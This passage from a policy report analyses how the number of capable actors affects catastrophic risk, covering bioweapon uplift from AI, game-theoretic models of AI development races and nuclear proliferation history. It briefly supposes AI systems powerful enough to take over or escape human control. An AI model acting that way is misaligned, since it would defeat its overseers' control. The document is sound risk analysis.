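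Sandberg and Nelson's model concerns the ability to attack, but powerful actors may have less reason to do so. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* finds no evidence that any state has directly tried to develop a biological weapon that could threaten human existence, though it warns that deterrence could create an incentive to develop one. Rebecca Hersman and Cassidy Nelson, whom Mauroni quotes in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, think the attention to lone attackers leaves states and terrorist groups "dangerously under-examined". Righetti's figures exclude both groups, so they are not an estimate of the total risk.

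### How long until somebody succeeds

Sotos's formula for median survival turns these yearly risks into waiting times. With Righetti's estimates, the median wait for an epidemic is about 460 years without the AI system and 66 years with it.

A long median can hide a considerable risk in the near future. If 10,000 people each have a one-in-ten-million chance per year of ending civilization, the median survival time is about 700 years, but the risk reaches 1 per cent after only ten. Sotos recommends planning with the shorter figure, which also shows how little time there may be to develop a defence. (He even suggests that the model could explain why astronomers have found no other civilizations. With a million capable entities and a yearly chance of one in a billion each, only one civilization in 10^24 would last 56,000 years.)

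The model gives everyone the same yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, which is questionable when the motive is malice. Suppose instead that one person in a million is certain to attack and nobody else ever would. There is then an 84 per cent chance that the 180,000 genetics authors Sotos counted include no attacker, in which case civilization is safe at least until somebody new joins them. In the remaining 16 per cent of cases, they include at least one attacker and, as Sotos notes, the survival time is zero.

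The best policy depends on how many people could become dangerous. If only a few people are dangerous and they stay that way, screening people before they acquire the skills could remove most of the risk. If almost anyone could become dangerous after a personal crisis, screening people once would miss most future attackers.

### How much AI helps novices

It is hard to identify the barriers to a biological attack, and even harder to know whether AI is lowering them (Transformer, *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*). *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public laboratory trial so far. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to complete a series of tasks that resemble the process of making a virus. All of them could use the internet, and half could also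 use leading AI models without the usual safety filters.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The AI group got further through most of the intermediate steps, however. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent range of 0.74 to 2.62. AI may therefore have helped somewhat or not at all, but a very large effect is unlikely.

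The difference in completion rates is consistent with anything from a loss of about 10 percentage points to a gain of about 7. The top of that range is below the 10-point gain in Righetti's scenario, but the two aren't directly comparable because that scenario involves a harder virus and three months of work. If AI made everyone except the biologists 1.4 times as likely to succeed in the laboratory, the yearly risk in the table would rise from 0.16 to 0.18 per cent. If it made them 2.62 times as likely, the risk would rise to 0.23 per cent. These increases are small because the biologists account for most of the risk.

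The volunteers may have had an easier time than real attackers. They had a fully equipped laboratory and no reason to hide, and 84 per cent attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions. Righetti estimates that of the attackers who spend a month on a biological weapon, about a third would continue for three months and 8 per cent for a year. Forecasters expect most of the STEM graduates who succeed to need at least six months, so AI would have to speed up the work considerably to help people who give up sooner.

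Tests on a computer can't settle the matter either. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) gave novices written questions and programming tasks, which can measure whether AI helps people find information and make plans, but not whether they acquire the hands-on skill that Danzig thought Aum lacked.

The models used in the laboratory trial are now well over a year old, and some of the failures were due to model errors. The models often gave wrong answers in a task that required them to analyse genetic sequences and recommend materials. More accurate models could remove that obstacle even if they were no better at teaching hands-on skills.

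## Racing teams: how more competitors change the care each one takes

A company may become reckless because of its rivals, whereas the attackers in Righetti's estimates don't turn malicious because somebody else might start an epidemic first. If rivalry does make companies reckless, the share of capable actors who are dangerous depends on how many capable actors there are, and a regime can't treat the share and the number as separate problems.

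*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) presents the best-known model of this effect. In this model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. None wants a disaster, but each can get ahead by taking fewer precautions.

### The model

In this model, n teams race to build AI. Each team's capability, c, is a random number equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and μ. Each team chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first and wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, regardless of the other teams' safety levels.

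The value of μ determines how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. A team that gives up all its precautions gains one point. That lets the least capable team possible draw level with the most capable if μ is 1, but closes only a quarter of the gap between them if μ is 4.

Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for an equilibrium in the teams' choices of safety level.

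In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. This is plausible because a company knows its budget and staff but may not know how hard the remaining problems are. All teams are then in the same position, so they choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n.

Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, however many rivals it has. Winning instead of losing improves its payoff by e if the AI works, which has probability s. The expected gain is therefore ε × s × e / μ. The cost arises only if the team would have won anyway, which has probability 1/n, because its AI is then more likely to cause a disaster. The expected cost is ε/n. The team stops cutting its precautions when the gain equals the cost, so

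s = μ / (en)

and the risk of disaster is

1 − μ / (en)

as long as μ is less than en. Otherwise every team chooses complete safety and there is no risk. With e and μ both equal to 1, the risk is 50 per cent for two teams, 80 per cent for five and 90 per cent for ten.

In this case, extra rivals reduce each team's expected loss from cutting corners, while the gain doesn't depend on the number of teams. The chance that a team's own precautions will decide whether there is a disaster is 50 per cent with two teams but only 10 per cent with ten, so each team has less reason to take them.

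Enmity and the number of teams appear in the formula only as a product. Ten teams with an enmity of 0.5 are exactly as dangerous as five teams with an enmity of 1, so making rivals half as hostile helps as much as halving their number.

The race also leaves the teams worse off. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on the model, gives a formula for each team's expected payoff. If e and μ are both 1, the expected payoff for each of two teams is 0.25, compared with 0.5 if both chose complete safety. For each of five teams, it is 0.04 instead of 0.2. They would all gain from an agreement to be careful, but each would then be tempted to break it.

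### How racing differs from the curse

In the unilateralist's curse, each additional actor is another chance for somebody to make a harmful mistake, even if the others carry on as before. A race has only one winner, so a fifth team would add no risk if all five took the same care as the original four. The added risk comes from every team taking less care. If e is 1 and μ is 4, for example, four teams all choose complete safety. If a fifth joins, the teams' motives stay the same, but all five lower their safety to 0.8 and the risk rises from zero to 20 per cent.

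The required stopping rate also depends less on the number of actors in a race than it does when every actor can cause its own catastrophe. Suppose a regime can stop some share of the disasters that would otherwise happen, and must hold the risk of disaster to 1 per cent when e and μ are 1. It must stop 98 per cent of them with two teams, 98.8 per cent with five and 99 per cent with a hundred. When every actor can cause its own catastrophe, multiplying the number of actors by a hundred cuts the share of disasters the regime can let through to a hundredth. In a race, going from two teams to a hundred only halves that share, because there is still just one winner. This assumes that the teams don't become more careless because they expect the regime to catch their mistakes.

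### What teams know about one another

The results change if teams know something about capabilities. When each team knows only its own, let K stand for en − e + 1. The risk of disaster is

1 − μn / ((n + 1)K) if μ is less than K, and K^n / ((n + 1)μ^n) otherwise.

When every team knows everyone's capability, the risk is

1 − μ / (e(n + 1)) if μ is less than e.

If μ is larger than e, the term (μ − e)^(n + 1) / (e(n + 1)μ^n) has to be added to this. The table gives the risks for an enmity of 0.5.

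| Capabilities each team knows | μ = 1, two teams | μ = 1, five teams | μ = 4, two teams | μ = 4, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 56% | 72% | 4.7% | 4.0% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 12% | 27% |

More teams usually mean more risk, but in the second row, at μ = 4, five teams that know only their own capability are slightly safer than two.

A team that knows it is very capable can be careful because it will probably win anyway, so only less capable teams take risks. With two teams, a team chooses complete safety if its capability is at least 1.5 out of 4. With five teams, it needs at least 3. The additional rivals therefore make the weaker teams less careful. But the best of five teams is likely to be more capable than the best of two. With five teams, the winner takes some risk in 24 per cent of races instead of 14, but the risk in those races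 averages 17 per cent instead of 33. Overall, the risk is slightly lower with five teams.

The advantage of having more teams soon disappears. At μ = 4, the risk is about 3 per cent with three or four teams, 6 per cent with six and 34 per cent with ten. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that dividing teams would be useful only in very specific situations, and that encouraging them to merge is generally better.

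When every team knows everyone's capability, the most capable team wins, but its safety depends on its lead over the second. Suppose the leader chooses a safety level of s and is ahead by Δ. The second team could overtake it by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ, and its expected payoff would equal that level. If it holds back, its expected payoff is s × (1 − e), where e is the enmity between the teams. Overtaking isn't worthwhile if the lead is at least s × e, so the leader can choose a safety level of up to Δ/e. With an enmity of 0.5, a lead of 0.5 allows complete safety, but a lead of 0.1 allows a safety level of only 0.2, which means an 80 per cent risk of disaster.

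With more teams, the top two tend to be closer together. At μ = 4, the average lead is 1.3 with two teams and 0.67 with five, so the risk rises from 12 to 27 per cent.

This also explains why knowing rivals' capabilities can be more dangerous than knowing only one's own. If teams know only their own capability, a careless winner is likely only when all of them have low capability, which becomes very rare as μ grows. If they know everyone's, a careless winner is likely whenever the top two are close. With five teams, raising μ from 4 to 8 cuts the risk from 4.0 to 0.1 per cent when teams know only their own capability, but only from 27 to 14 per cent when they know everyone's. At μ = 1, however, knowing everyone's capability is safer, because a team can see when it has a comfortable lead. Teams are at least as safe when they know no one's capability, not even their own, as in either of these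 cases.

### Information about capabilities and information about conduct

In Armstrong's model, the slightest lead guarantees victory. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) include luck in their model in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. They call a race decisive if a small lead greatly improves the chance of winning, and find that decisive races are usually more dangerous. Revealing capabilities can make competitors relax if they learn they are far apart, or compete harder if they learn they are close. According to an earlier draft, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), public information is more dangerous than private information only when the race is highly decisive, and is often safer when luck matters more.

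The model has two competitors, so it doesn't show what happens when others join. But a close race for the lead is more likely with more competitors, so revealing capabilities would probably do less good and more harm as their number grows.

Knowing whether rivals have slowed down is different from knowing how capable they are. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms whose research creates a shared risk of a disaster that would end all their profits. Each firm decides when to stop its research for good. If each immediately sees when the other stops, then under the model's assumptions neither goes beyond a certain level of technology, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will follow. If they find out too slowly, both may race until disaster strikes, because a firm that stopped would fall behind for a long time before its rival reacted.

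With perfect observation, the argument works for any number of firms. When one stops, the others see it, and each knows that the others would see if it stopped too. But this requires every firm to trust that its rivals are rational. Fudenberg and Koh also consider a rival that might never stop, whatever the danger. The danger remains if even one firm carries on, so what matters is whether all of a firm's rivals would stop. If a firm is 95 per cent sure of each rival independently, it can be only 81 per cent sure that all of four rivals would stop, and 38 per cent sure that all of nineteen would.

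Faster monitoring doesn't always help when trust is limited. It reduces a firm's loss from stopping first, but also its loss from racing on until there is proof that the rival has stopped. At middling levels of trust, speeding up monitoring can therefore eliminate an equilibrium in which both firms stop immediately, and restore cooperation only once monitoring is very fast.

In *Racing to the Precipice*, the harmful information was about capabilities. An inspector might avoid that harm by confirming that a company has stopped training new models without revealing how good its existing ones are.

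### Three models, two directions

More recent models that vary the number of competitors give conflicting results about its effect. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) supports the original conclusion. In its model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed, and the risk of catastrophe rises.

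Above a critical market size, firms race even though they expect building the technology to do them more harm than good. A catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins", as Dziuda says in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. A company can therefore sincerely warn about a race it has joined.

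Giving each firm more resources always speeds up development, but the effect on risk reverses at the critical market size. When there are few competitors, more computing power may make the race safer, because firms can spend more on both safety and speed. Limiting access to chips could then increase risk, even though it would reduce risk in a more crowded market.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantifies a similar race, in which each lab chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. A catastrophe at any lab ruins them all. A lab that speeds up alone adds only a fraction of the danger that all the labs would add if they sped up together, but it gets the full advantage of arriving earlier and a better chance of winning the commercial prize.

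Gan measures this incentive by calculating how much an extra month's delay would have to reduce the total hazard before a lab accepted it. The required reduction is 5.0 percentage points with two labs, 8.3 with three and 10.6 with four. It would be 0.25 under a rule that bound every lab. Because of this incentive, two labs each spend 11 per cent of their computing power on capability research, three each spend 50 per cent, and four each spend 95 per cent, the most the model allows.

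*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) reaches the opposite conclusion. In this earlier model, each competitor decides how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more powerful, and so more likely to win, but beyond some unknown point they cause a catastrophe that kills everyone. The least restricted technology determines the risk, whether or not it wins.

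The probability of catastrophe in Polborn's main example is

1 / (1 + (N² / (N − 1)) × (1 + π/N) / (απ))

where N is the number of competitors, π is the value of winning compared with the loss from a catastrophe, and α is how strongly the contest favours the most powerful technology. The table uses π = 0.1 and α = 30 for this model, Gan's main calibration, and e = μ = 1 for Armstrong's model without information.

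| Competitors | Armstrong's model: only the winner's care matters | Gan's model: labs share a fixed total hazard | Polborn's model: the most reckless competitor sets the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 53% | 42% |
| 3 | 67% | 75% | 39% |
| 4 | 75% | 81% | 35% |
| 5 | 80% | 81% | 32% |

The risk rises in two columns and falls in the third, and that difference is what matters here. The levels depend on the chosen parameters and are not forecasts. Gan's calibration, for example, assumes that three labs racing at full speed have a 75 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe.

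Armstrong's and Polborn's models give different results because they make different assumptions about what a careless competitor risks if it loses. In Armstrong's, a team's carelessness does no harm unless the team wins, so it has less reason to be careful when it has many rivals. In Polborn's, a competitor can destroy the world even if it would have lost the contest. Carelessness is therefore almost as dangerous with nine rivals as with one, but with nine, a small advantage is less likely to decide the contest, so competitors have less to gain from carelessness and become more cautious.

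The main danger from AI could plausibly come from the first system powerful enough to take over, in which case the winner's precautions matter most. It is also plausible that several labs will have systems that could escape human control, and then the losers' precautions matter too.

Polborn's result holds if winning is worth no more to any competitor than avoiding a catastrophe. Even then, there is always an equilibrium in which everyone is as reckless as possible, because nobody gains by being careful when somebody else isn't.

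The competitor that values winning most determines how reckless all of them are. If more competitors join, one of them may value winning more than anyone already in the race. In the example, two competitors with π = 0.1 have a 42 per cent risk. If three more join and one of them has π = 0.2, the risk rises to 48 per cent instead of falling to 32 per cent. This resembles the unilateralist's curse, except that the extreme actor values winning unusually highly instead of making an unusually optimistic estimate. In this model, adding competitors is therefore safe only if the newcomers value winning no more than the existing ones do.

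Gan's result depends partly on dividing a fixed total hazard among the labs. If each lab instead adds its own fixed hazard, labs may race less hard as rivals join, which is closer to Polborn's result. But more labs could then cause a catastrophe, and in Gan's calculations for one to five labs, the total risk still rises as labs are added.

One lab slowing down alone reduces the risk much less than a rule for all of them. If one of Gan's three labs slows to the pace that would be best for the group, the other two cut their research from 50 to 35 per cent of computing power, and the risk falls from 75 to 57 per cent. It would fall to 6 per cent if all three slowed down. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that rivals should slow down in response to a credible commitment, but judging by Gan's figures, their response may be far too small.

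In Gan's model, labs would also have no incentive to race if they all published their discoveries immediately, since nobody could then get ahead. In practice, labs publish late and keep some research private. Publication would also reach people outside the race, so it could make a few developers less reckless while increasing the number of other capable actors.

### Races between two competitors

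Many other models include only two competitors. They help explain when a race can be avoided, but they can't show directly what adding a third would do.

In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) study a pact in which the leader shares some of its discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue the most dangerous technology. The shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race if the leader breaks the agreement. Paying the laggard to stay out wouldn't work, because the leader would have no reason to continue the payments once it was far enough ahead, and a laggard paid all at once could start racing again.

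When being first is very valuable, the pact works only if the gap between leader and laggard is neither too large nor too small. A laggard that is far behind can't threaten the leader, and one that is nearly level presumably has too good a chance of winning to agree. More competitors would probably make such pacts harder to arrange, because the leader would have to reach an agreement with each laggard, and some might be too close or too far behind. A pact with one laggard would also be worth less if another could still join the race.

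Competing firms may find it easier to hold back when the danger is greater. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady rate. They risk disaster whenever the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety. If the risk is low, the firms race. If it is high, they can limit development to the pace of safety research, and racing without limit is no longer an equilibrium. At intermediate levels of risk, either can happen, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

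Suppose a firm's own progress at full speed raises its profits at a rate of 2, its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1, and safety advances at half the maximum speed of development. The firms can't sustain restraint if the effective yearly hazard is below 0.5. Between 0.5 and 1 they may race or hold back, and above 1 all-out racing is no longer stable. Delays in detecting a rival's progress matter mainly in the middle range, where a firm might build a large lead in secret before the other responds.

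*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) applies similar reasoning to two states. Pausing can be in a state's interest if it considers a catastrophe worse than losing to its rival. But if it considers losing worse, racing may be the only stable outcome, even though both states know that the race will probably end in catastrophe. The states are most tempted to cut corners when neither is ahead, as in Armstrong's model with public information.

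People seem particularly willing to take risks when they are behind. Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had participants choose between safe and unsafe development in each round of a race between two companies. The safe choice moved a company forward one step, while the unsafe choice moved it one and a half steps but increased the risk of a setback. Players didn't know in advance how many rounds the race would last, and the leader at the end won a prize. Falling behind led people to make more unsafe choices, and their general attitude to risk doesn't seem to fully explain their behaviour.

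If this is also true in larger races, adding competitors could increase the share of reckless ones, because at most one of two companies can be behind at any time, but four of five can be. In the experiment, a setback hurt only the company that had taken the risk, whereas a catastrophe could hurt everyone. That might make people more careful, or less careful because others would share the harm.

Domingos and Han also built an evolutionary model, in which strategies that do well become more common. Some players are always safe, some are always unsafe, and two kinds adapt to what happens. Competition can favour adaptive players who make unsafe choices. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) extends the game to more than two companies and uses language models as players. The language models' policies are more extreme than people's.

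Stafford and Trager question how well the evolutionary approach fits a catastrophe. They point out that an earlier model by Han and colleagues assumes a process like natural selection can weed out unsafe developers. That assumption makes sense if an accident ruins only the developer responsible, but not if the first serious accident ruins careful developers too.

### One winner, equal enmity and costly safety

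The assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster is doubtful, since a losing team may also have a dangerous system. In their 2022 draft, Emery and colleagues let the loser's safety contribute to the overall risk, and the race becomes more dangerous as that contribution grows. Losers tend to be less capable and take fewer precautions, and each competitor is tempted to rely on the other's efforts. A race with many teams has many losers, so Armstrong's model may understate its danger.

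First place may also be worth less than the model assumes. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that competition can make firms release AI too early if there is an advantage to being first, but that firms may also wait too long because they hope to learn from a rival's experience.

Assuming that all teams have equal enmity simplifies the mathematics but can hide a risk. Suppose two teams know nothing about capabilities and μ is 1. If both have an enmity of 0.5, they choose complete safety. If one has an enmity of 1 and the other doesn't care who wins, the average is still 0.5, but the hostile team lowers its safety to 0.82 while the other remains completely safe. The hostile team wins two thirds of the time, and the total risk of disaster is 12 per cent. Average enmity can therefore understate the risk, because more hostile teams take more risks and are more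 likely to win as a result. Armstrong and colleagues also leave out enmities above 1, where a team would prefer a disaster to its rival's success.

The models also assume a trade-off between safety and speed. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) notes that this trade-off exists even when precautions speed up development, as long as the company could have sped it up more by spending the same money on something else. If a safer system is also more reliable and sells better, the trade-off is smaller, and additional competitors should do less harm.

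Competition doesn't always lead to a race to the bottom, even when speed is valuable. Drug companies, for example, want to reach the market first but still test their products. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* attributes this mainly to regulation, liability and market forces, which make companies bear more of the cost of their failures. Liability can also encourage AI companies to prevent ordinary accidents, but it is less suited to a catastrophe, because the company responsible might no longer exist or be able to pay for the damage.

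Requiring more safety work without limiting speed may also achieve less than expected. Gan considers the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. It includes safety controls and audits but no limit on the pace of development. If the three labs in Gan's model had to use 25 per cent of their computing power for safety instead of 5, they would also raise the share for capability research from 50 to 75 per cent, leaving nothing for customers. The risk would fall from 75 to 54 per cent. If the labs also had a common limit on research, it would fall to 4 per cent.

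## Nuclear weapons: why only nine states have them

Rivalry also drove the nuclear arms race, but far fewer countries joined it than people once feared. In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, John F. Kennedy said he was haunted by the feeling that there might be ten by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975 (*The President's News Conference*, 1963). In fact there were about six in 1970 and seven in 1975.

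| Year | Nuclear-armed states | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 1 | United States |
| 1949 | 2 | Soviet Union |
| 1952 | 3 | United Kingdom |
| 1960 | 4 | France |
| 1964 | 5 | China |
| 1975 | 7 | Israel and India |
| 1989 | 9 | Pakistan and South Africa |
| 1991 | 8 | South Africa has dismantled its weapons |
| 2006 | 9 | North Korea |

The dates for Israel, Pakistan and South Africa are approximate, because none of them announced its first weapon. Five states built nuclear weapons between 1945 and 1964. Only five more have done so in the sixty-two years since, and one of them, South Africa, gave its weapons up.

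Many more than nine states could have built nuclear weapons. In 2004 Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, cited estimates that forty or more countries knew how to build them. Sweden and Switzerland both explored nuclear weapons and stopped. Germany and Japan have the necessary industry but haven't built a bomb. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan had Soviet warheads on their territory when the Soviet Union collapsed, and sent them to Russia. So the number of capable actors is several times nine, and the nonproliferation regime has succeeded mainly because most of them don't try to build weapons.

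### Knowledge was not the main barrier

In 1964 the Livermore weapons laboratory in California began the Nth Country Experiment to test whether a country with limited resources could design a nuclear weapon without access to secrets. According to the National Security Archive (2025), which has published the declassified records, the laboratory gave the task to three young physicists in all, who had just finished their doctorates. They could use only unclassified publications, and they communicated with the supervising committee in writing so that its members' reactions could not give them hints.

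They had a finished design after about three years. A veteran weapons designer told them it would have produced an explosion of the same order of magnitude as the one at Hiroshima.

The experiment doesn't show that anyone with access to public sources could do the same. The physicists were in the top quarter of American PhDs in their field and could use the laboratory's computers, and the veteran designer doubted that just any three physicists would have succeeded. The physicists also didn't have to build the weapon, which takes practical skills that people learn mostly from one another.

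But the main obstacle was producing fissile material, the plutonium or highly enriched uranium that a bomb needs, which would take most of the money and labour. Three people produced the design, while the project's report estimated that a country would need $60 million for a reactor and processing plants, and another $10 million a year to run them with a staff of several hundred. The National Security Archive still considers access to fissile material the most significant barrier to proliferation.

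Kennedy had hoped that a nuclear test ban would help keep the number down. The physicists concluded that their design was credible without a test, but they saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without one. A test ban could therefore limit how far a new nuclear state advanced, but could not reliably stop it from getting a first bomb.

### What held the number down

Fissile material is so hard to make that governments can concentrate on a small number of plants. The Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges members without nuclear weapons to admit IAEA inspectors, who keep accounts of the material and install cameras and seals. This works well at plants the inspectors know about. After the 1991 Gulf War, they learned that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme alongside the sites they had been inspecting. The IAEA then asked states to give it wider powers to look for undeclared nuclear work.

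Export controls make it harder to build a secret plant. India's 1974 test used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, and the main supplier countries responded by agreeing on common rules for nuclear exports. Governments must constantly defend such rules against commercial interests. At the same news conference in 1963, Kennedy said that because many allies depended on trade, there was always pressure to dilute the Western list of strategic goods that companies could not sell to communist countries.

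Inspections and export controls make a bomb harder to build, and security guarantees make countries less likely to want one. The United States promised to defend its allies, with nuclear weapons if necessary, which gave countries such as West Germany and Japan less reason to acquire their own. It also threatened to withdraw that support in the 1970s, when South Korea and Taiwan were working towards a bomb. Israel went further and bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007.

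States may also want nuclear weapons for reasons that a security guarantee doesn't address. The political scientist Scott Sagan's *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?* (1996) challenged the common view that national security explains most decisions. According to South Asian Voices, Sagan argues that a bomb can also serve politicians and officials at home, or symbolise a state's modernity and identity. Domestic politics and symbolism can also explain restraint. A government that wants a bomb for prestige may not give it up in return for military protection, but it might if other states came to regard the weapon as a disgrace.

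### How good the regime had to be

The regime has had serious failures. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, took designs for uranium-enrichment equipment from his workplace in the Netherlands and used them in Pakistan's weapons programme. His network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. One leak helped four countries, so their attempts were not independent.

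North Korea joined the treaty in 1985. In 1992 inspectors found discrepancies in its account of its plutonium. Years of negotiations, threats and aid followed, but North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimates in *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) that North Korea now has around 60 warheads and enough material for at least 30 more.

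By a rough count, twelve governments without nuclear weapons have pursued or seriously explored them since the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970. India, Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea succeeded, while the other two thirds (Argentina, Brazil, Iran, Iraq, Libya, South Korea, Syria and Taiwan) have not. That share probably overstates the regime's effect, since Argentina and Brazil gave up largely for their own reasons. If all twelve had succeeded and only South Africa had disarmed, there would now be seventeen nuclear states, about as many as Kennedy feared.

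Twelve attempts in fifty-six years is about one every five years. At that rate, the share of attempts a regime must stop depends on how many new nuclear states the world will tolerate.

| New nuclear states tolerated | Required stopping rate |
|---|---|
| One every ten years | 53% |
| One every fifty years | 91% |
| One every hundred years | 95% |

The actual rate since 1970 has been one new nuclear state every fourteen years. With forty capable actors, the assumptions used at the start of this report would require a stopping rate of 97.5 per cent. A much lower rate has been enough for the nuclear regime because few states try to build nuclear weapons, and because a new nuclear state is not in itself a catastrophe.

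The slowness of weapons programmes has also helped, because it gives other countries more time to discover them. Suppose a programme takes ten years and the rest of the world has a one-in-five chance of discovering it each year. The chance of discovering it before it succeeds is 89 per cent. If the programme took only two years, the chance would be 36 per cent. But discovering a programme does not always stop it. North Korea carried out its test fourteen years after the inspectors' finding.

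These figures would be worse if one new nuclear state encouraged others. *Japan, South Korea not for nuclear weapons* (Dang, 2026) reports a survey which found that if either country moved first to acquire nuclear weapons, support for doing so could rise rapidly in the other. If each new nuclear state led to an average of 0.5 more, every initial failure would eventually produce two nuclear states in total, and the regime would have to halve its rate of initial failures to get the same result.

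### Waltz and Sagan on whether more is worse

All this assumes that each additional nuclear state makes the world more dangerous, which the political scientist Kenneth Waltz disputed. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981), he argued that these weapons make the potential losses from war so great that governments become extremely careful. In his view, a state with a nuclear arsenal that could survive an attack doesn't need to conquer territory to be safe, and its enemies have little reason to attack it, since they "might lose everything".

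Waltz's evidence was mainly historical. The Second World War began twenty-one years after the First ended, but the major powers had then gone thirty-five years without fighting another general war, despite decolonization and intense hostility. Waltz contrasted the caution of Kennedy and Khrushchev in the Cuban missile crisis with the carelessness of Britain and France before the Crimean War, when they expected an easy victory. It seemed odd to Waltz that people expected future nuclear states to do what existing ones had never done. (Waltz gave part of the credit for the peace to the fact that there were only two superpowers, which makes it harder to say how much the weapons contributed.)

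Sagan replied in *More Will Be Worse*, a revised version of a 1994 article. For deterrence to work between two states, neither may attack while the other is still building its first weapons, both arsenals must be able to survive a first strike, and no weapon may go off by accident or without authority. Every state has an interest in meeting these conditions, but states act through armed forces and other large organisations, which follow fixed routines and have interests of their own. Officers, for example, tend to favour decisive attacks and to think less about the aftermath of a war, so they may be more drawn to a preventive strike than civilians are.

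Sagan tested this mostly on the United States because he reasoned that any problems in a professional force under firm civilian control would probably be worse elsewhere. He found many such problems. During the Cuban crisis, the Air Force launched a test missile from a base in California, and crews at a site in Montana gave themselves the ability to launch their missiles independently. Many newer nuclear states have military governments or weak civilian ones. Sagan compared the superpowers' survival of the Cold War to walking across thin ice, which doesn't prove that others could safely follow.

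The two arguments partly concern different dangers. Waltz's is about deliberate war between states that can retaliate, and much of Sagan's is about accidents and loss of control. Accidents should increase with the number of arsenals, while the risk of war depends more on the number of hostile pairs. Nine states form 36 pairs and twenty-five form 300, though most pairs are not hostile.

Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and William Riker, whom Sagan cites, went further than Waltz. They argued that the chance of a conflict between two countries turning nuclear would fall to zero if every country had nuclear weapons. Even if that were true, the transition could be dangerous, because it would first increase the number of pairs of countries in which only one side has the bomb. With nine nuclear states among the 193 members of the United Nations, there are 1,656 such pairs. With twenty-five there would be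 4,200, and the number would keep rising until about half of all countries were armed. Bueno de Mesquita and Riker therefore favoured spreading the weapons selectively, to countries that already faced a nuclear-armed enemy.

The historical record can't settle the dispute between Waltz and Sagan. Nuclear states have had their weapons for a total of roughly 540 state-years, and none has used one in war since August 1945. If each state had a 0.01 per cent chance of starting a nuclear war each year, the chance of such a record would be 95 per cent. It would still be 58 per cent if the yearly risk were 0.1 per cent, and would fall to 7 per cent if the risk were about 0.5 per cent. For nine states, the total yearly risk would be about 0.1, 0.9 and 4.4 per cent respectively. The record is therefore strong evidence against very high risks, but it is consistent with Waltz's optimism and much of Sagan's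 pessimism.

Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) calls the debate unfair because Sagan has to be right only once, while Waltz has to be right every time. This is a good reason for caution, though it leaves out the conventional wars that nuclear weapons may have prevented. If Waltz is right about those, an additional nuclear state could make war less frequent overall and still raise the chance of nuclear war. For a regime meant to prevent catastrophes, the added risk of nuclear war matters more.

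Waltz also welcomed only a gradual spread. He considered the slow pace fortunate because rapid changes can be unsettling, and he thought even a doubling from seven nuclear states to fourteen during the 1980s would be surprising.

### The nuclear regime in 2026

The number of nuclear states has not changed for twenty years, but SIPRI describes the regime as weakening. In May 2026, members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) failed for the third review conference in a row to agree on a final document. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that the nine states had 9,745 warheads available for use in January, about 130 more than a year before. This strains the NPT's central bargain, in which other states forgo the bomb and the nuclear powers move towards disarmament.

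Confidence in American protection also affects how many states try to build nuclear weapons. SIPRI reports that several European states, including Germany, want arrangements with France and Britain in addition to those they have with the United States. In South Korea, a Gallup poll in August found 65 per cent in favour of having nuclear weapons and 30 per cent against (Kim, 2026, Segye Ilbo). If these governments lost confidence in American protection, the number of attempts could rise even though no state had become more capable.

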